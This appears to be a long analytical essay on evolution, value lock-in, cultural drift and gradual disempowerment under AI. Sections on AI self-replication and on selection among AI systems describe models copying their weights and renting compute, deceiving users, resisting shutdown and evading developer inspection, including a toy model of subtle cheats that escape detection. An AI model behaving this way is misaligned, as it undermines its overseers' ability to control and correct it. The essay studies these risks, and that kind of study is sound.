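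Chen and colleagues argue against designing a probe to shut down when it stops recognising other probes as its own kind. Linking recognition to shutdown makes it more likely that a single mutation will damage both and produce a predator that can eat only probes. The population would then oscillate instead of growing. They would rather let mutants that eat everything take over, since the number of probes would keep rising. That makes sense if the aim is to have as many probes as possible, but it would be a disaster for anyone who had sent the probes to create happy lives.

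Predators might never catch the leading probes. Wiley notes that the originals fly outwards in all directions at top speed, and a predator has to stop and build copies just as they do. The model Chen and colleagues use does not represent spatial position, so it probably fits the region behind the frontier better than the frontier. Both predator models also assume that the mutation occurs. If copying were as accurate as majority voting could make it, predators might never arise unless somebody designed them.

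### Runaway nanomachines

K. Eric Drexler raised a similar fear about much smaller machines in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. If someone built a microscopic machine that could copy itself from ordinary materials, its descendants might turn everything into grey goo. Suppose such a machine weighs a trillionth of a gram and copies itself every 1,000 seconds. After about 132 doublings, or 37 hours, its descendants would weigh as much as the Earth.

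Real machines would need energy and give off heat. Robert Freitas estimated in 2000 that they would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they warmed the planet by no more than about 4°C. As a rough check, if converting a kilogram of living matter releases 100 megajoules, and there are about 10^15 kilograms of it, the total is 10^23 joules. Over 20 months, this is about 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, similar to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. To finish in a day, the machines would have to release almost ten times as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Machines that worked faster would therefore be easier to detect, but people would have less time to stop them.

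Grey goo doesn't have to evolve, because it could consist of exact copies of one machine. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that nanomachines would hardly evolve at all. He says selection produces complex new features only if replicators compete for limited resources and also have large differences in traits and in reproduction, a lasting link between the two, accurate inheritance over many generations, and frequent births that replace much of the population. Corporations don't meet these conditions, mainly because a company's spin-offs don't resemble it closely enough for the effects of selection to accumulate.

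Self-replicating nanomachines could copy their instructions so accurately that they might hardly vary. Yudkowsky cites a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt the instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble them completely. He admits that some errors in the machines' bodies might still pass from one generation to the next, as prions (misfolded proteins) make other proteins misfold. But he expects any benefit from these errors to be tiny. In his example, a lucky error cuts the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. Machines with the error would need more than a billion generations to grow from 1% of the population to 99%, but the machines would use up the Earth after about 130 generations. Few machines would die after that, so there would be little room for new ones.

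A commenter replied that a dangerous change need not be complex. If the machines replicate until a separate circuit switches them off, a single mutation that breaks this circuit could start runaway growth. Similarly, a rare type of colonist could come to dominate Hanson's frontier without evolving anything new.

This is a good reply, but how much it matters depends on the precautions. Suppose that 1,000 bits specify the switch, and any error in them disables it without harming anything else. With an error rate of 10^−15 per bit, the chance of losing the switch is 10^−12 per copy, or about 10% over the 100 billion copies needed to explore the galaxy. Majority voting would reduce that overall chance to about 3 × 10^−16. Encryption would help too, because a machine with altered instructions wouldn't work. These precautions wouldn't help if someone left out the switch on purpose.

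### Can AI systems copy themselves?

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post was more worried about the machines' software than their hardware, because programs copy quickly and accurately and can spread wherever machines communicate. AI systems are programs, and evaluators have started to test whether these systems can copy themselves without help.

By 2025, evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute had found that leading AI systems could carry out many of the separate steps of self-replication, such as renting computing power, writing programs that spread by themselves, and copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from a poorly protected server. They were less reliable at passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long. The evaluators ran these tests in simplified settings. AI systems have improved quickly since then, so these weaknesses may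 not last.

Even a system that could do all of this would not necessarily evolve. Selection requires variation, and exact copies of one model, like identical uploads, have none. Copies could differ if they were trained further, or if they stored new memories and instructions and passed these on. For selection to occur, these differences would also have to affect how many copies kept running, which would depend on who paid for their computing power and whether anyone shut them down.

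If AI systems trained their own successors, they could produce inherited differences far faster than copying errors would, and those differences need not be random. Companies already choose which models to keep and copy, but this selection doesn't require a model to copy itself. To detect evolution, evaluators would have to follow several generations of copies and measure whether inherited differences affected how many survived.

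## Do values last when competition is weak?

Accurate copying could preserve a probe's instructions for a million generations, but people have never passed on their values that accurately. Even in societies that face no rivals, children disagree with their parents, fashions change, and people revise their beliefs when they learn new facts. Weaker competition would therefore remove one cause of change and leave the others. Some theorists think values in such a world could become fixed for millions of years, but Hanson thinks they would drift until the societies that held them declined.

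### A simple hazard model

Suppose that a value has the same chance h of disappearing in every century. Statisticians call h a hazard, and the chance that the value survives n centuries is

(1 − h)^n.

With a hazard of 1%, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 0.99^100 ≈ 37%. Over a million years it falls to about 2 in 10^44. An even chance of lasting a million years, or 10,000 centuries, requires a hazard below

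ln 2 / 10,000 ≈ 0.00007,

or 0.007% per century.

History can't show that any hazard is this low. Even with a hazard of 14% per century, a religious doctrine would have a 5% chance of lasting 2,000 years. There have been many doctrines, so a few should last that long by luck, and people mostly remember the survivors.

The model assumes that a lost value never returns. If it had a 1% chance of returning each century, the same as its chance of disappearing, the probability that it is present would approach 50% instead of zero.

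The model also assumes that the hazard is known. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001% per century. The chance of a value lasting a million years is then about 45%, nearly all of it from the 0.001% case. Using the average hazard of 0.5% would give a chance of less than one in 10^21. Anyone who thinks there is a fair chance that values could become extremely stable should therefore expect some of them to last, even if the average hazard looks far too high for that.

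Finally, the model keeps the hazard constant, which is the assumption that believers in lock-in dispute most.

### How values might become fixed

Lock-in usually means that some values or institutions persist for a very long time with little chance of change. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) uses a broader definition, under which a feature of society is locked in once people could rule out most of the ways it might have turned out in the long run. A society could therefore be locked into an endless cycle of boom and bust. The philosopher William MacAskill adopts this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which builds on the earlier paper's argument.

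The argument depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Assadi defines as AI that can do almost all human labour more cheaply or better than people can. MacAskill imagines a government that dominates the world and wants to keep its constitution for ever. It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, and gives it control of the army and police, which by then consist of machines. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so no single accident can destroy them all. As the enforcing AGIs learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

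This scheme deals with several ordinary causes of value change. Error correction, as in the earlier copying calculation, would keep the stored goals intact. Assadi contrasts this with writing, the best way people now have to preserve values, which loses information as soon as someone puts a value into words. If an AGI's goals did drift, its guardians could restore an earlier version.

Death also causes change, since successors often disagree with the people they replace. But digital minds need not age, and medicine might one day stop humans from ageing too. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin had uploaded himself in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Rulers who did die could still design their successors to agree with them. If every citizen were also designed to approve of the dictatorship, it might not need surveillance.

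People might also deliberately modify their own minds. A religious zealot, for example, could make his faith immune to evidence. This might not make values more stable overall, because people who can rewrite their preferences can also do so by mistake or on a whim.

Even a society that copied its values perfectly could lose them to an invader or a new technology. MacAskill argues that both dangers could end. A single dominant power would have no rivals, and a strong defensive advantage would let several powers defend what they had indefinitely. There might also eventually be no important technologies left to invent. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot.

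None of this has to be in place at the start. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, and then use those twenty years to make itself secure for the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose a government has a 10% risk of losing power in its first ten years. If that risk stayed the same in every later decade, it would have a 35% chance of lasting a century. If instead each period of 10% risk is twice as long as the one before, the government has a 17% chance of lasting through 17 periods, or 1.3 million years. If the risk also halves from one period to the next, it has an 81% chance of never losing power. Lasting control therefore requires the risk per year to keep falling quickly, but that risk doesn't have to be tiny at the beginning.

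MacAskill suggests that America's founders may already have achieved this for some liberal values, if the United States wins the race to build superintelligence and builds those values into it. Assadi quotes John Adams, who predicted in 1787 that America's institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years". Two and a half centuries is too short to test either claim. MacAskill estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be, and that most of this third has nothing to do with human extinction or AI takeover.

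### What could still break a lock-in?

Hanson (2022) rejected an earlier version of this argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of *What We Owe the Future*. He pointed out that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Individuals change their values too. Software never dies, but programmers keep altering it and it gradually stops working well. He also argued that immortality doesn't prevent competition, since bacteria compete and biologists until recently thought that individual bacteria were immortal.

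These examples show that a long life isn't enough to make values last. They are weaker evidence against the whole scheme, because nobody can bring back a city as it was in 1900 and ask its people whether they approve of what came later. Hanson's other doubts are more damaging. Like the earlier sceptic about checking successors, he doubts that engineers could isolate and protect an AI's values. He also doubts that any one power will take over the world, and says that even one that did would meet aliens in about a billion years.

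Unforeseen events could also end a regime. MacAskill expects advanced AI to forecast far better than any past government, and expects fewer surprises once technology stops changing. But a regime has an even chance of lasting a million years only if the expected number of fatal surprises in that time is no more than 0.7. Keeping copies in many places protects it from fires and earthquakes, but not from a mistake that every copy makes.

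Identical rulers might also disagree, because if their shared values included personal power, they would have a reason to fight each other. Each copy of Stalin would presumably want to be the one in charge, and the original had a long record of killing colleagues he distrusted. The scheme works better for impersonal goals, such as upholding a constitution, because two copies with such a goal want the same thing.

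It is harder to define what keeping a value means when the guardians are still learning. Suppose a constitution gives each person one vote, and a citizen then makes a million copies of himself. The guardians could give him a million votes or one, and defend either as faithful to the text. If they reload the original AGI to ask what its makers meant, it will have no information about copied citizens, so the guardians will have to explain the situation, and the way they explain it may determine the answer.

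MacAskill's account of lock-in includes values that contain a procedure for their own revision. This makes lock-in easier to achieve, but we can predict less from it. Two civilisations could start with the same procedure, learn things in a different order, and end up with very different laws. In the hazard model, a constitution's wording might have a hazard close to zero while the judgements people base on it have a high one.

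### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

Lock-in theorists worry that values may stop changing, while Hanson worries that they are changing too fast and in the wrong direction. His list *My Culture Posts* contains dozens of posts on the subject, most from 2024 and early 2025. He sets out the theory most fully in *Our Big Oops* (2025).

Hanson calls a norm adaptive if it helps the culture that holds it to last and spread, and maladaptive if it does the opposite. He compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver can correct the steering faster than the road bends. In his view, cultures once corrected maladaptive norms fast enough to keep up with changing conditions. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, largely independent of one another and reluctant to change. War, famine and disease often destroyed them. Conditions changed slowly,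 with the population doubling about every thousand years. When a culture adopted a maladaptive norm, neighbouring cultures soon took its place.

Hanson thinks all of this has since changed for the worse. Those cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and then, at least among elites, into a single world culture. Wealth, health and peace mean cultures hardly ever die. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years. And people most admire activists who change their society's values, usually for reasons unrelated to whether the culture will last.

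Hanson thinks technology and business keep improving because firms can each try a different method, and the bad methods fail. He sees a problem with norms that a whole society enforces. One couple can't change the age at which people are expected to finish their education, or how much respect parents receive. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, a later summary, he says people should have changed their methods and kept their basic goals, but since the start of the modern era they have too often changed both.

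Hanson supports this with an analogy to biology. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of one of his 2024 talks, gives as its first premise that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them. This premise is weak because, as Lewontin warned, direct evidence for selection on such large units is lacking. But Hanson's conclusion doesn't need the analogy, because selection can't act on a norm that is the same everywhere.

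A simple equation shows what the theory does need. Let g be the gap between a society's norm and the fittest one. In every generation, selection closes a fraction k of the gap, and changing conditions widen it by v. The gap then settles at

g = v/k.

If v is 1 and k is 0.5, the gap is 2. If selection becomes ten times weaker, the gap grows to 20. If conditions also change fifty times faster, which is Hanson's comparison for economic growth, the gap grows to 1,000.

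Random changes in the norm do less damage. If their typical size is 1 per generation, the norm stays about 1.2 away from the fittest one when k is 0.5, and about 3.2 away when k is 0.05. The distance grows without limit only when k is zero. So the theory depends more on norms failing to keep up with new conditions than on norms changing at random, although the word "drift" suggests the opposite.

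The fraction k could also include deliberate correction. A society that notices a harmful norm can drop it without first being conquered by a neighbour. In Price's terms, transmission can remove harmful norms, as selection would. Hanson therefore also has to claim that people are bad at noticing which norms are harmful. He argues that innovators in politics, art and religion mostly lack the evidence to choose well, whereas engineers and businesses soon find out when something fails.

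### Does low fertility show drift?

Hanson's main evidence is that people are having fewer children. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports on an analysis that found humanity is probably now below replacement fertility, the number of births needed to keep the population steady, for the first time in history. In *Five Slogans*, Hanson says annual births peaked in 2016 and expects the population to start falling in about thirty years. He thinks innovation would then almost stop.

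He is less sure of his other examples, which include mental illness, drug addiction, complicated laws, and too much spending on medicine and education. People may well regret them, but that doesn't show these things make a culture less likely to last.

Fertility is a better example, because it directly affects how many successors a culture leaves. Hanson remarks in *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* that healthy species don't shrink in times of peace and plenty. But he also accepts that low fertility may have begun with habits that used to be useful and now misfire, as in Bostrom's example of contraception. People also seek status, which now requires many years of education, and they have pensions where they once relied on children. Such misfires could happen however strong cultural evolution was, but Hanson claims that strong cultural evolution would correct them sooner.

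He asked five AI language models to estimate how much sooner, and took a middle answer of about 5.5 times. A problem that a healthy process would correct in 50 years would therefore now take 275 years to correct. The estimate is hardly evidence, since the models had no measurements to work from either. One reader objected that language models are especially likely to invent an answer to a question like this.

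In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) offers an economic explanation for falling fertility. He and Patrick Norrick estimate that modern life makes it cheap to have no children and expensive to have a third, and find that the decline has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries. But both this explanation and Hanson's predict falling fertility in poorer countries, which are acquiring modern schools, jobs and cities at the same time as they copy the values of world elites. A better test of the two would compare groups that face similar costs but have different norms.

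Fertility has also fallen almost everywhere, whereas random drift across a hundred independent cultures would raise it in about half of them. Hanson replies that there is now only a single culture. He also argues that some drift has a direction, because people who no longer have to behave like farmers go back to behaving like foragers. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he argues that foragers were egalitarian, settled disputes by talking until they agreed, and became more playful when they felt safe, and that rich societies are becoming more like them.

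The second reply doesn't explain low fertility well. Foragers who had fewer than two surviving children per couple would have died out. Ten thousand years of farming may also have changed human genes, so people's natural habits may be partly those of farmers. And a theory that allows both random and directed change can explain almost any trend after the fact.

### Will fertile groups take over?

Hanson predicts that insular religious groups with large families will replace today's dominant culture within a few centuries. His examples are the Amish, a Christian group in North America that avoids much modern technology, and the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews. He says both are doubling every twenty years. In *Four Culture Fixes*, he makes the forecast conditional on nobody building human-level AI soon.

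The EA Forum post *retrospective on shall the religious inherit the earth* puts the Amish population at about 5,000 in 1920 and 280,000 in 2013. The population doubled about every sixteen years, even though a substantial number of Amish leave. At Hanson's slower rate of one doubling every twenty years, 280,000 people would become eight billion in just under 300 years.

He compares this to the rise of Christianity, which he says doubled every twenty years for three centuries, an increase of about 33,000 times. But most of that growth must have come from converts, because many children died young in the ancient world and large families alone could hardly have produced it. The Amish, by contrast, grow almost entirely by having children, and they lose members to the society around them.

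A small model shows how much this loss matters. Suppose that couples in a fertile group have n children, a share r of whom stay in the group for life. Those who leave have m children per couple, like everyone else. The group grows if rn is more than 2. Its share of the whole population eventually settles at

(rn − m) / (n − m),

provided that rn is more than m.

If couples in the group have six children and couples elsewhere have 1.6, the group grows as long as more than a third of its children stay. If 80% stay, it eventually makes up 73% of the population. If only half stay, it still grows by 50% per generation, but it never exceeds 32% of the population, because the people who leave and their descendants sustain the majority culture. To become a majority, the group must keep more than 63% of its children.

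Whether Hanson or Caplan is right may depend on r, the share of children who stay in insular groups. In *Hanson-Caplan*, a conversation between the two, a reader of Caplan took him to believe that Western culture is winning because it is better, and noted that this conflicts with Hanson's forecast. If many children of insular families keep choosing the majority culture, it can survive despite having too few children of its own. But r may rise over time. If children inherit a willingness to stay, those who leave will not pass their temperament on to the group's next generation, so fewer people in each generation will want to leave.

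High fertility could also spread without any insular groups. When family sizes vary, the average child comes from a larger family than the average couple has. If couples have 1.6 children on average, with a variance of 1.6, the average child grows up in a family of

1.6 + 1.6/1.6 = 2.6 children.

If children inherit a tenth of their parents' difference from the average, the next generation will have 0.1 more children per couple. At that rate, fertility would take five generations, or about 150 years, to rise from 1.6 to 2.1.

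The main criticism of such models is that they hold everything else constant. World fertility has fallen from about five children per woman in the 1960s to a little over two, far more than an inherited gain of 0.1 per generation could offset. Inherited traits that raise fertility now may also stop doing so. Since contraception became available, a wish for children has probably affected fertility more than a strong sex drive has, and another invention could change this again. The genetic influence on fertility that Bostrom cites was measured in particular societies and may not hold in others.

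If insular groups took over, Hanson expects that they would become rich and peaceful, form another world culture, and then drift too. This cycle might repeat indefinitely, and each fall could remove things he values in the present civilisation, such as democracy, gender equality and open inquiry. He argues that these will last only as part of a culture that is adaptive overall. That seems right, but whenever open inquiry became a disadvantage, even an adaptive culture would be under pressure to define it more narrowly.

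One of Hanson's readers pointed out that fertile groups outcompeting everyone else is the kind of cultural evolution he says is missing. Hanson calls fertility the main remaining selection pressure, but he thinks it works too slowly to save the present civilisation. His proposals in *Four Culture Fixes* would mostly make selection stronger or faster. They include founding new fertile groups that keep more modern values, letting companies run governments, and rewarding leaders according to market forecasts of how many successors their group will have. Hanson thinks competition among human-level AIs would strengthen cultural selection only if the AIs were free to develop their own cultures.

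### Can anyone tell moral progress from drift?

Many changes Hanson calls maladaptive are ones that other people call moral progress. Both descriptions can be true, since a norm can be right and still lead to fewer children. In passages that Hanson quotes in his 2022 review, MacAskill says that moral views improve mainly through reason, reflection and empathy. Hanson doubts that deliberation by experts has changed values much so far.

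History alone can't settle whether values have improved. Most people can name several ways in which they have, but random drift would produce the same impression. Suppose a society's values are a point on a line that moves one step left or right at random in each generation. The typical distance between today's values and those of t generations ago is √t, so it is 5 steps for 25 generations ago and 10 steps for 100. People who judge the past by today's values will find that the further back they look, the worse people were. They will see a long history of improvement even though the changes were random.

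The same person would expect morals to get worse from now on, since future values will move away from today's just as past values moved towards them. So random drift would lead people to believe that morals have improved up to now and to fear that they are about to decay.

Evidence of a steady trend would count against pure chance. If values moved one step in the same direction every generation, they would be 100 steps away after 100 generations, whereas steps in random directions would typically leave them about 10 steps away. But a steady trend could come from better moral reasoning or just from growing wealth. Societies reaching the same conclusions without any contact would be stronger evidence of better reasoning. If Hanson is right that there is now only one world culture, though, few independent societies are left to compare.

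Looking at why a particular view changed may be more useful. People might have turned against slavery because they learned what it was like for the enslaved, or because machines had made it unprofitable. In the second case, we would expect the old view to return if slavery became profitable again. Historians can sometimes find out which explanation fits, and psychologists can test whether people keep a view after learning what caused them to hold it.

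That would distinguish responses to reasons from other kinds of change but would not be enough to identify progress, because people also respond to bad arguments. Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, describes formal models as tools for understanding cultural dynamics, from individual decisions to recurring patterns. Such models can help show whether selection, chance or persuasion changed a norm. Judging whether the change was an improvement also requires a moral standard, and people who disagree about morals will use different ones.

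Lock-in would make this uncertainty more serious. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If morals advance the same way, people who designed their successors to agree with them would stop the drift that Hanson fears, but also any progress that depended on children rejecting their parents' views.

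## In what sense could a civilisation be misaligned?

Engineers call an AI system misaligned when it does something other than what its developers or users want. Several writers now apply the word to whole societies. A civilisation has no developer, so these writers have to say whose wants it fails to serve, and their answers differ.

### Three standards

Assadi compares the world that competition produces with the one that the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition began. The standard is what those actors wanted then, not what is right. A compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied still counts as chosen, and so does a market that a government sets up on purpose.

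*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) defines a system's alignment as the degree to which it satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. The paper doesn't claim that an aligned system is just. Hanson's worry about cultural drift implies a different standard, under which a culture has gone wrong when its norms no longer help it last and spread, regardless of what anyone wants.

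By Assadi's standard, the change from foraging to farming was a clear case of misalignment, because most foragers would probably have refused it. By Hanson's standard, it was a success, because farming communities grew and held on to their land. By the standard of Kulveit and colleagues, the answer changes over time. The first farmers probably got less of what they wanted, if they were hungrier and sicker than foragers. But their descendants grew up wanting land, rain and children to help with the harvest, and in a farming society they could at least sometimes get these.

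Kulveit and colleagues admit that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. A society could therefore meet their standard by changing what people want instead of providing it. Assadi avoids this problem by using the wishes people had beforehand as his basis for comparison. He also warns that stopping competition later might not undo its effects, because people would choose their future with values that competition had already altered.

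Competition made early farming misaligned in the first two senses. In Hanson's sense, competition can instead correct misalignment, for example when more fertile groups replace a culture that has too few children. Someone who wants a better aligned civilisation may therefore want less competition or more, depending on which sense they mean.

### Why institutions have served people

The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* consists of six claims.

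1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want today, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If machines take over that work, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
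4. Some institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems may be better than people at winning those rewards.
5. The three systems are connected, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If all of them went wrong together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to be paid, and she has money to spend because an employer needs her work. Kulveit and colleagues report that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and that labour's share has stayed at about 60% for over a century.

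Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who wanted a skilled workforce and a willing army therefore had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, and they can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "rentier states", which depend less on their people because they are funded largely by oil or similar income. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and have less need to listen to everyone else.

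Ideas have also depended on people to survive, so a creed that ruined its community usually disappeared with it. This limited how much harm any creed could do.

A society's dependence on people's labour doesn't by itself explain why it treats them well. Slave-owners relied completely on slaves' work and treated them brutally. Workers have done better where they could leave, strike or vote. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, so institutions built while a state depended on its people can apparently outlast that dependence. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have committed terrible crimes while relying on human labour. They claim only that this reliance left people some influence, and that systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

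### What replacing people would change

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could eventually do the other work as well. A firm can copy a program far more cheaply than it can train a person, and needn't pay a minimum wage or social insurance contributions for it. Expectations may also speed up the change, because if people think machines will soon do a job, fewer will train for it, and employers will then need the machines.

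In a simplified model based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. High wages early in automation would therefore be weak evidence against the argument.

It matters whether human work shrinks only as a share of the economy or in absolute terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government collects 100 units of revenue, 60 of them from wages. It spends 10 on schools and hospitals, and without them wage revenue would halve. Even a government that cared only about money would keep them open, because closing them would save 10 but lose 30 in revenue.

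Now suppose that machines raise total revenue to 1,000 while wages still yield 60. Closing the schools and hospitals would still save 10 and lose 30. But a general strike, which could once have cost the government 60% of its revenue, could now cost it only 6%. If wages later yielded only 15, closing the schools and hospitals would save 10 and lose 7.5. In this example, citizens lose their bargaining power well before the government loses its financial reason to look after them.

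Kulveit and colleagues draw a similar distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to buy necessities. People could lose control of states in the same way. Elections might continue while machines drafted the laws and staffed the police. If those machines were built to obey orders, the government would no longer face the risk that its police would refuse to fire on a crowd.

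Their example for culture is from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some of those models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but the character spread partly because it was easy for models to reproduce.

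### Could one system correct the others?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can work against people as easily as for them, so people may not be able to rely on governments to restrain companies, or on public opinion to restrain governments. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both laws and attitudes.

They also argue that fixing a problem in one system can weaken another system. Suppose that machines do most of the work and the state taxes their owners to give everyone an income. This solves the immediate economic problem. But citizens now depend on the state for money, and the state no longer depends on them. If people also ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI, it gains power over what they read and hear.

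Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, imagine a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with one another. Such companies could grow without selling anything to people, and would then have no commercial reason to protect them. This scenario is a reply to the common objection that companies will always need human customers.

Another objection is that people could live on the machines' earnings if they owned them, much as Caplan's thrifty families live on land. Kulveit and colleagues reply with Millidge's example of English landowners, who started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. This is better evidence for relative than for absolute disempowerment, since many of the landowners' descendants remained rich, and the entrepreneurs who gained power were also humans with human wants.

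People might notice what was happening and stop it, but this could be very hard because each step benefits whoever takes it, and anyone who holds back may lose to competitors. For example, a country that limited AI to protect its citizens' influence could become weaker than one that did not. International agreements commonly face this problem, and they sometimes succeed.

The argument is a forecast, and on Kulveit and colleagues' own figures labour's share of the American economy had not yet fallen much when they wrote. They suggest watching that share, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of new laws. Sahoo (2026) simulates the process in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. In his model, governments keep moving staff and money to visible crises until they can no longer plan for anything else.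 The decline in human capacity to govern becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. Those dates follow from equations he chose, not from measurements of any government, so the simulation shows how the mechanism might work but not how soon it would.

### Selection of institutions against welfare

The argument about states is one case of a more general argument that doesn't require AI. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) summarises a talk about it. A society's institutions affect both how well its members live and how well it competes. Competition therefore selects among institutions, and a technology that looks harmless can make people worse off if it gives an advantage to institutions that treat them badly.

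Suppose that free societies score 10 for welfare and grow by 2% a year, while harsh ones score 4, grow by 1% and contain 1% of the world's people. A new technology makes everyone better off at first by adding one point to welfare everywhere, but it raises growth to 3% in free societies and 4% in harsh ones. Average welfare immediately rises from 9.9 to 10.9. As the harsh societies' share of the population grows, the average falls back to its old level after about 316 years and to 5.1 after about 951 years.

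Schaeffer, who was in the audience, couldn't decide whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The doubt is understandable, because it is hard to deny that institutions affect both welfare and success, but this doesn't show that the two conflict. If the technology had raised growth more in free societies, selection would have favoured them. Industrial technology may have had this effect, if states with educated and willing citizens became richer and stronger.

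A 2024 article by MacInnes and others, cited in Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment*, takes a pessimistic view of competition between states, in which "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Farming may have made people worse off in this way. *Gradual Disempowerment* in effect predicts that AI will do the same, because states would no longer gain an advantage from looking after their people.

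### Selection among AI systems

In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines might evolve and predicted that they would one day rule the world. Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) gives a modern version of this idea. He expected machine learning to make people much better at getting whatever they can measure, which could cause a slow catastrophe if the measurements left out what mattered. In the second part of his account, training produces "greedy" patterns of behaviour, which try to expand their own influence. He compared training to competitive economies and ecosystems, where such patterns also appear. They might come to dominate a system and then cause it to break down suddenly.

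Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, bases a similar fear on Lewontin's conditions. He expects AI systems to vary, because armies, companies and individuals will want different things from them. He also expects new systems to resemble old ones, since developers reuse designs and data even when they train a system from scratch, and some systems to spread more than others. Hendrycks concludes that natural selection will act on AI and that only its strength is uncertain.

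He then predicts which traits will spread. Being useful will help a system attract users, but so will merely appearing useful, for instance by telling people what they want to hear. Systems that are harder to switch off will last longer. Those that gain resources and influence will achieve more for their owners and so attract more users. An AI told not to break the law may also lose business to one told not to get caught. None of this requires an AI to want to survive, just as a liver fluke needs no such desire to drive an ant up a blade of grass, where a cow can eat it.

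Hendrycks calls these traits "selfish", but he uses the word very broadly. An AI that does a job and leaves a person unemployed counts as selfish even if it has no concept of a person. The same definition would apply to a power loom. It does not support his more worrying predictions, which are about deception and resistance to control.

### Who does the selecting?

The main published objection is that developers decide which AI systems to copy. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, compare AI with domestic animals. Breeders made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by preventing aggressive dogs from reproducing. Such breeding satisfies Lewontin's conditions just as well as competition among wolves does, but produces nearly the opposite traits. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a definition of selection that includes breeding and then drawing conclusions that hold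 only for blind selection.

They don't think domesticated AI systems are necessarily safe, because people also breed fighting dogs, and an army might select AI systems for being deadly. They accept that Hendrycks's conclusion would hold if AI systems ever "go feral", meaning that the systems copy themselves and compete without human supervision.

Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection, and replies that developers under competition select whatever keeps them in business, which may not be what they want. He adds that some dangerous traits will be hard to detect, and that by the time users find one, they may depend on the system too heavily to withdraw it. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI must already be selfish before it can hide its selfishness from developers, so the argument threatens to become circular. That charge is too strong, because selection always starts with some variation,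 and a selfish system might arise by accident. Their stronger argument is that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without provoking developers to select against it, and that nobody has given a good reason to expect this.

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks offered words where biologists and economists would offer a model. A very simple one, again with invented numbers, shows how much depends on inspection. Suppose that honest AI systems exactly replace themselves in each generation. Crude cheats win 5% more business, but developers catch and delete 20% of them. Subtle cheats win only 3% more, and developers catch 1%. The growth factors per generation are

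- honest systems: 1.00;
- crude cheats: 1.05 × 0.80 = 0.84;
- subtle cheats: 1.03 × 0.99 ≈ 1.02.

The crude cheats die out, while the subtle ones grow from 1% of the systems to nearly all of them in about 470 generations. Developers could prevent this by catching just 3% of the subtle cheats. If they released a new generation twice a year, they would have more than two centuries to improve their inspections. If the systems revised and copied themselves every day, developers would have about 15 months.

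*Evolvable AI*, an article by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in *PNAS* in April 2026, returns to the same distinction. It contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. According to HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, the article adds that an AI could pass on what it had learned and improve its own design, without waiting for lucky mutations. In Price's terms, change through transmission could then be very fast even if selection was slow.

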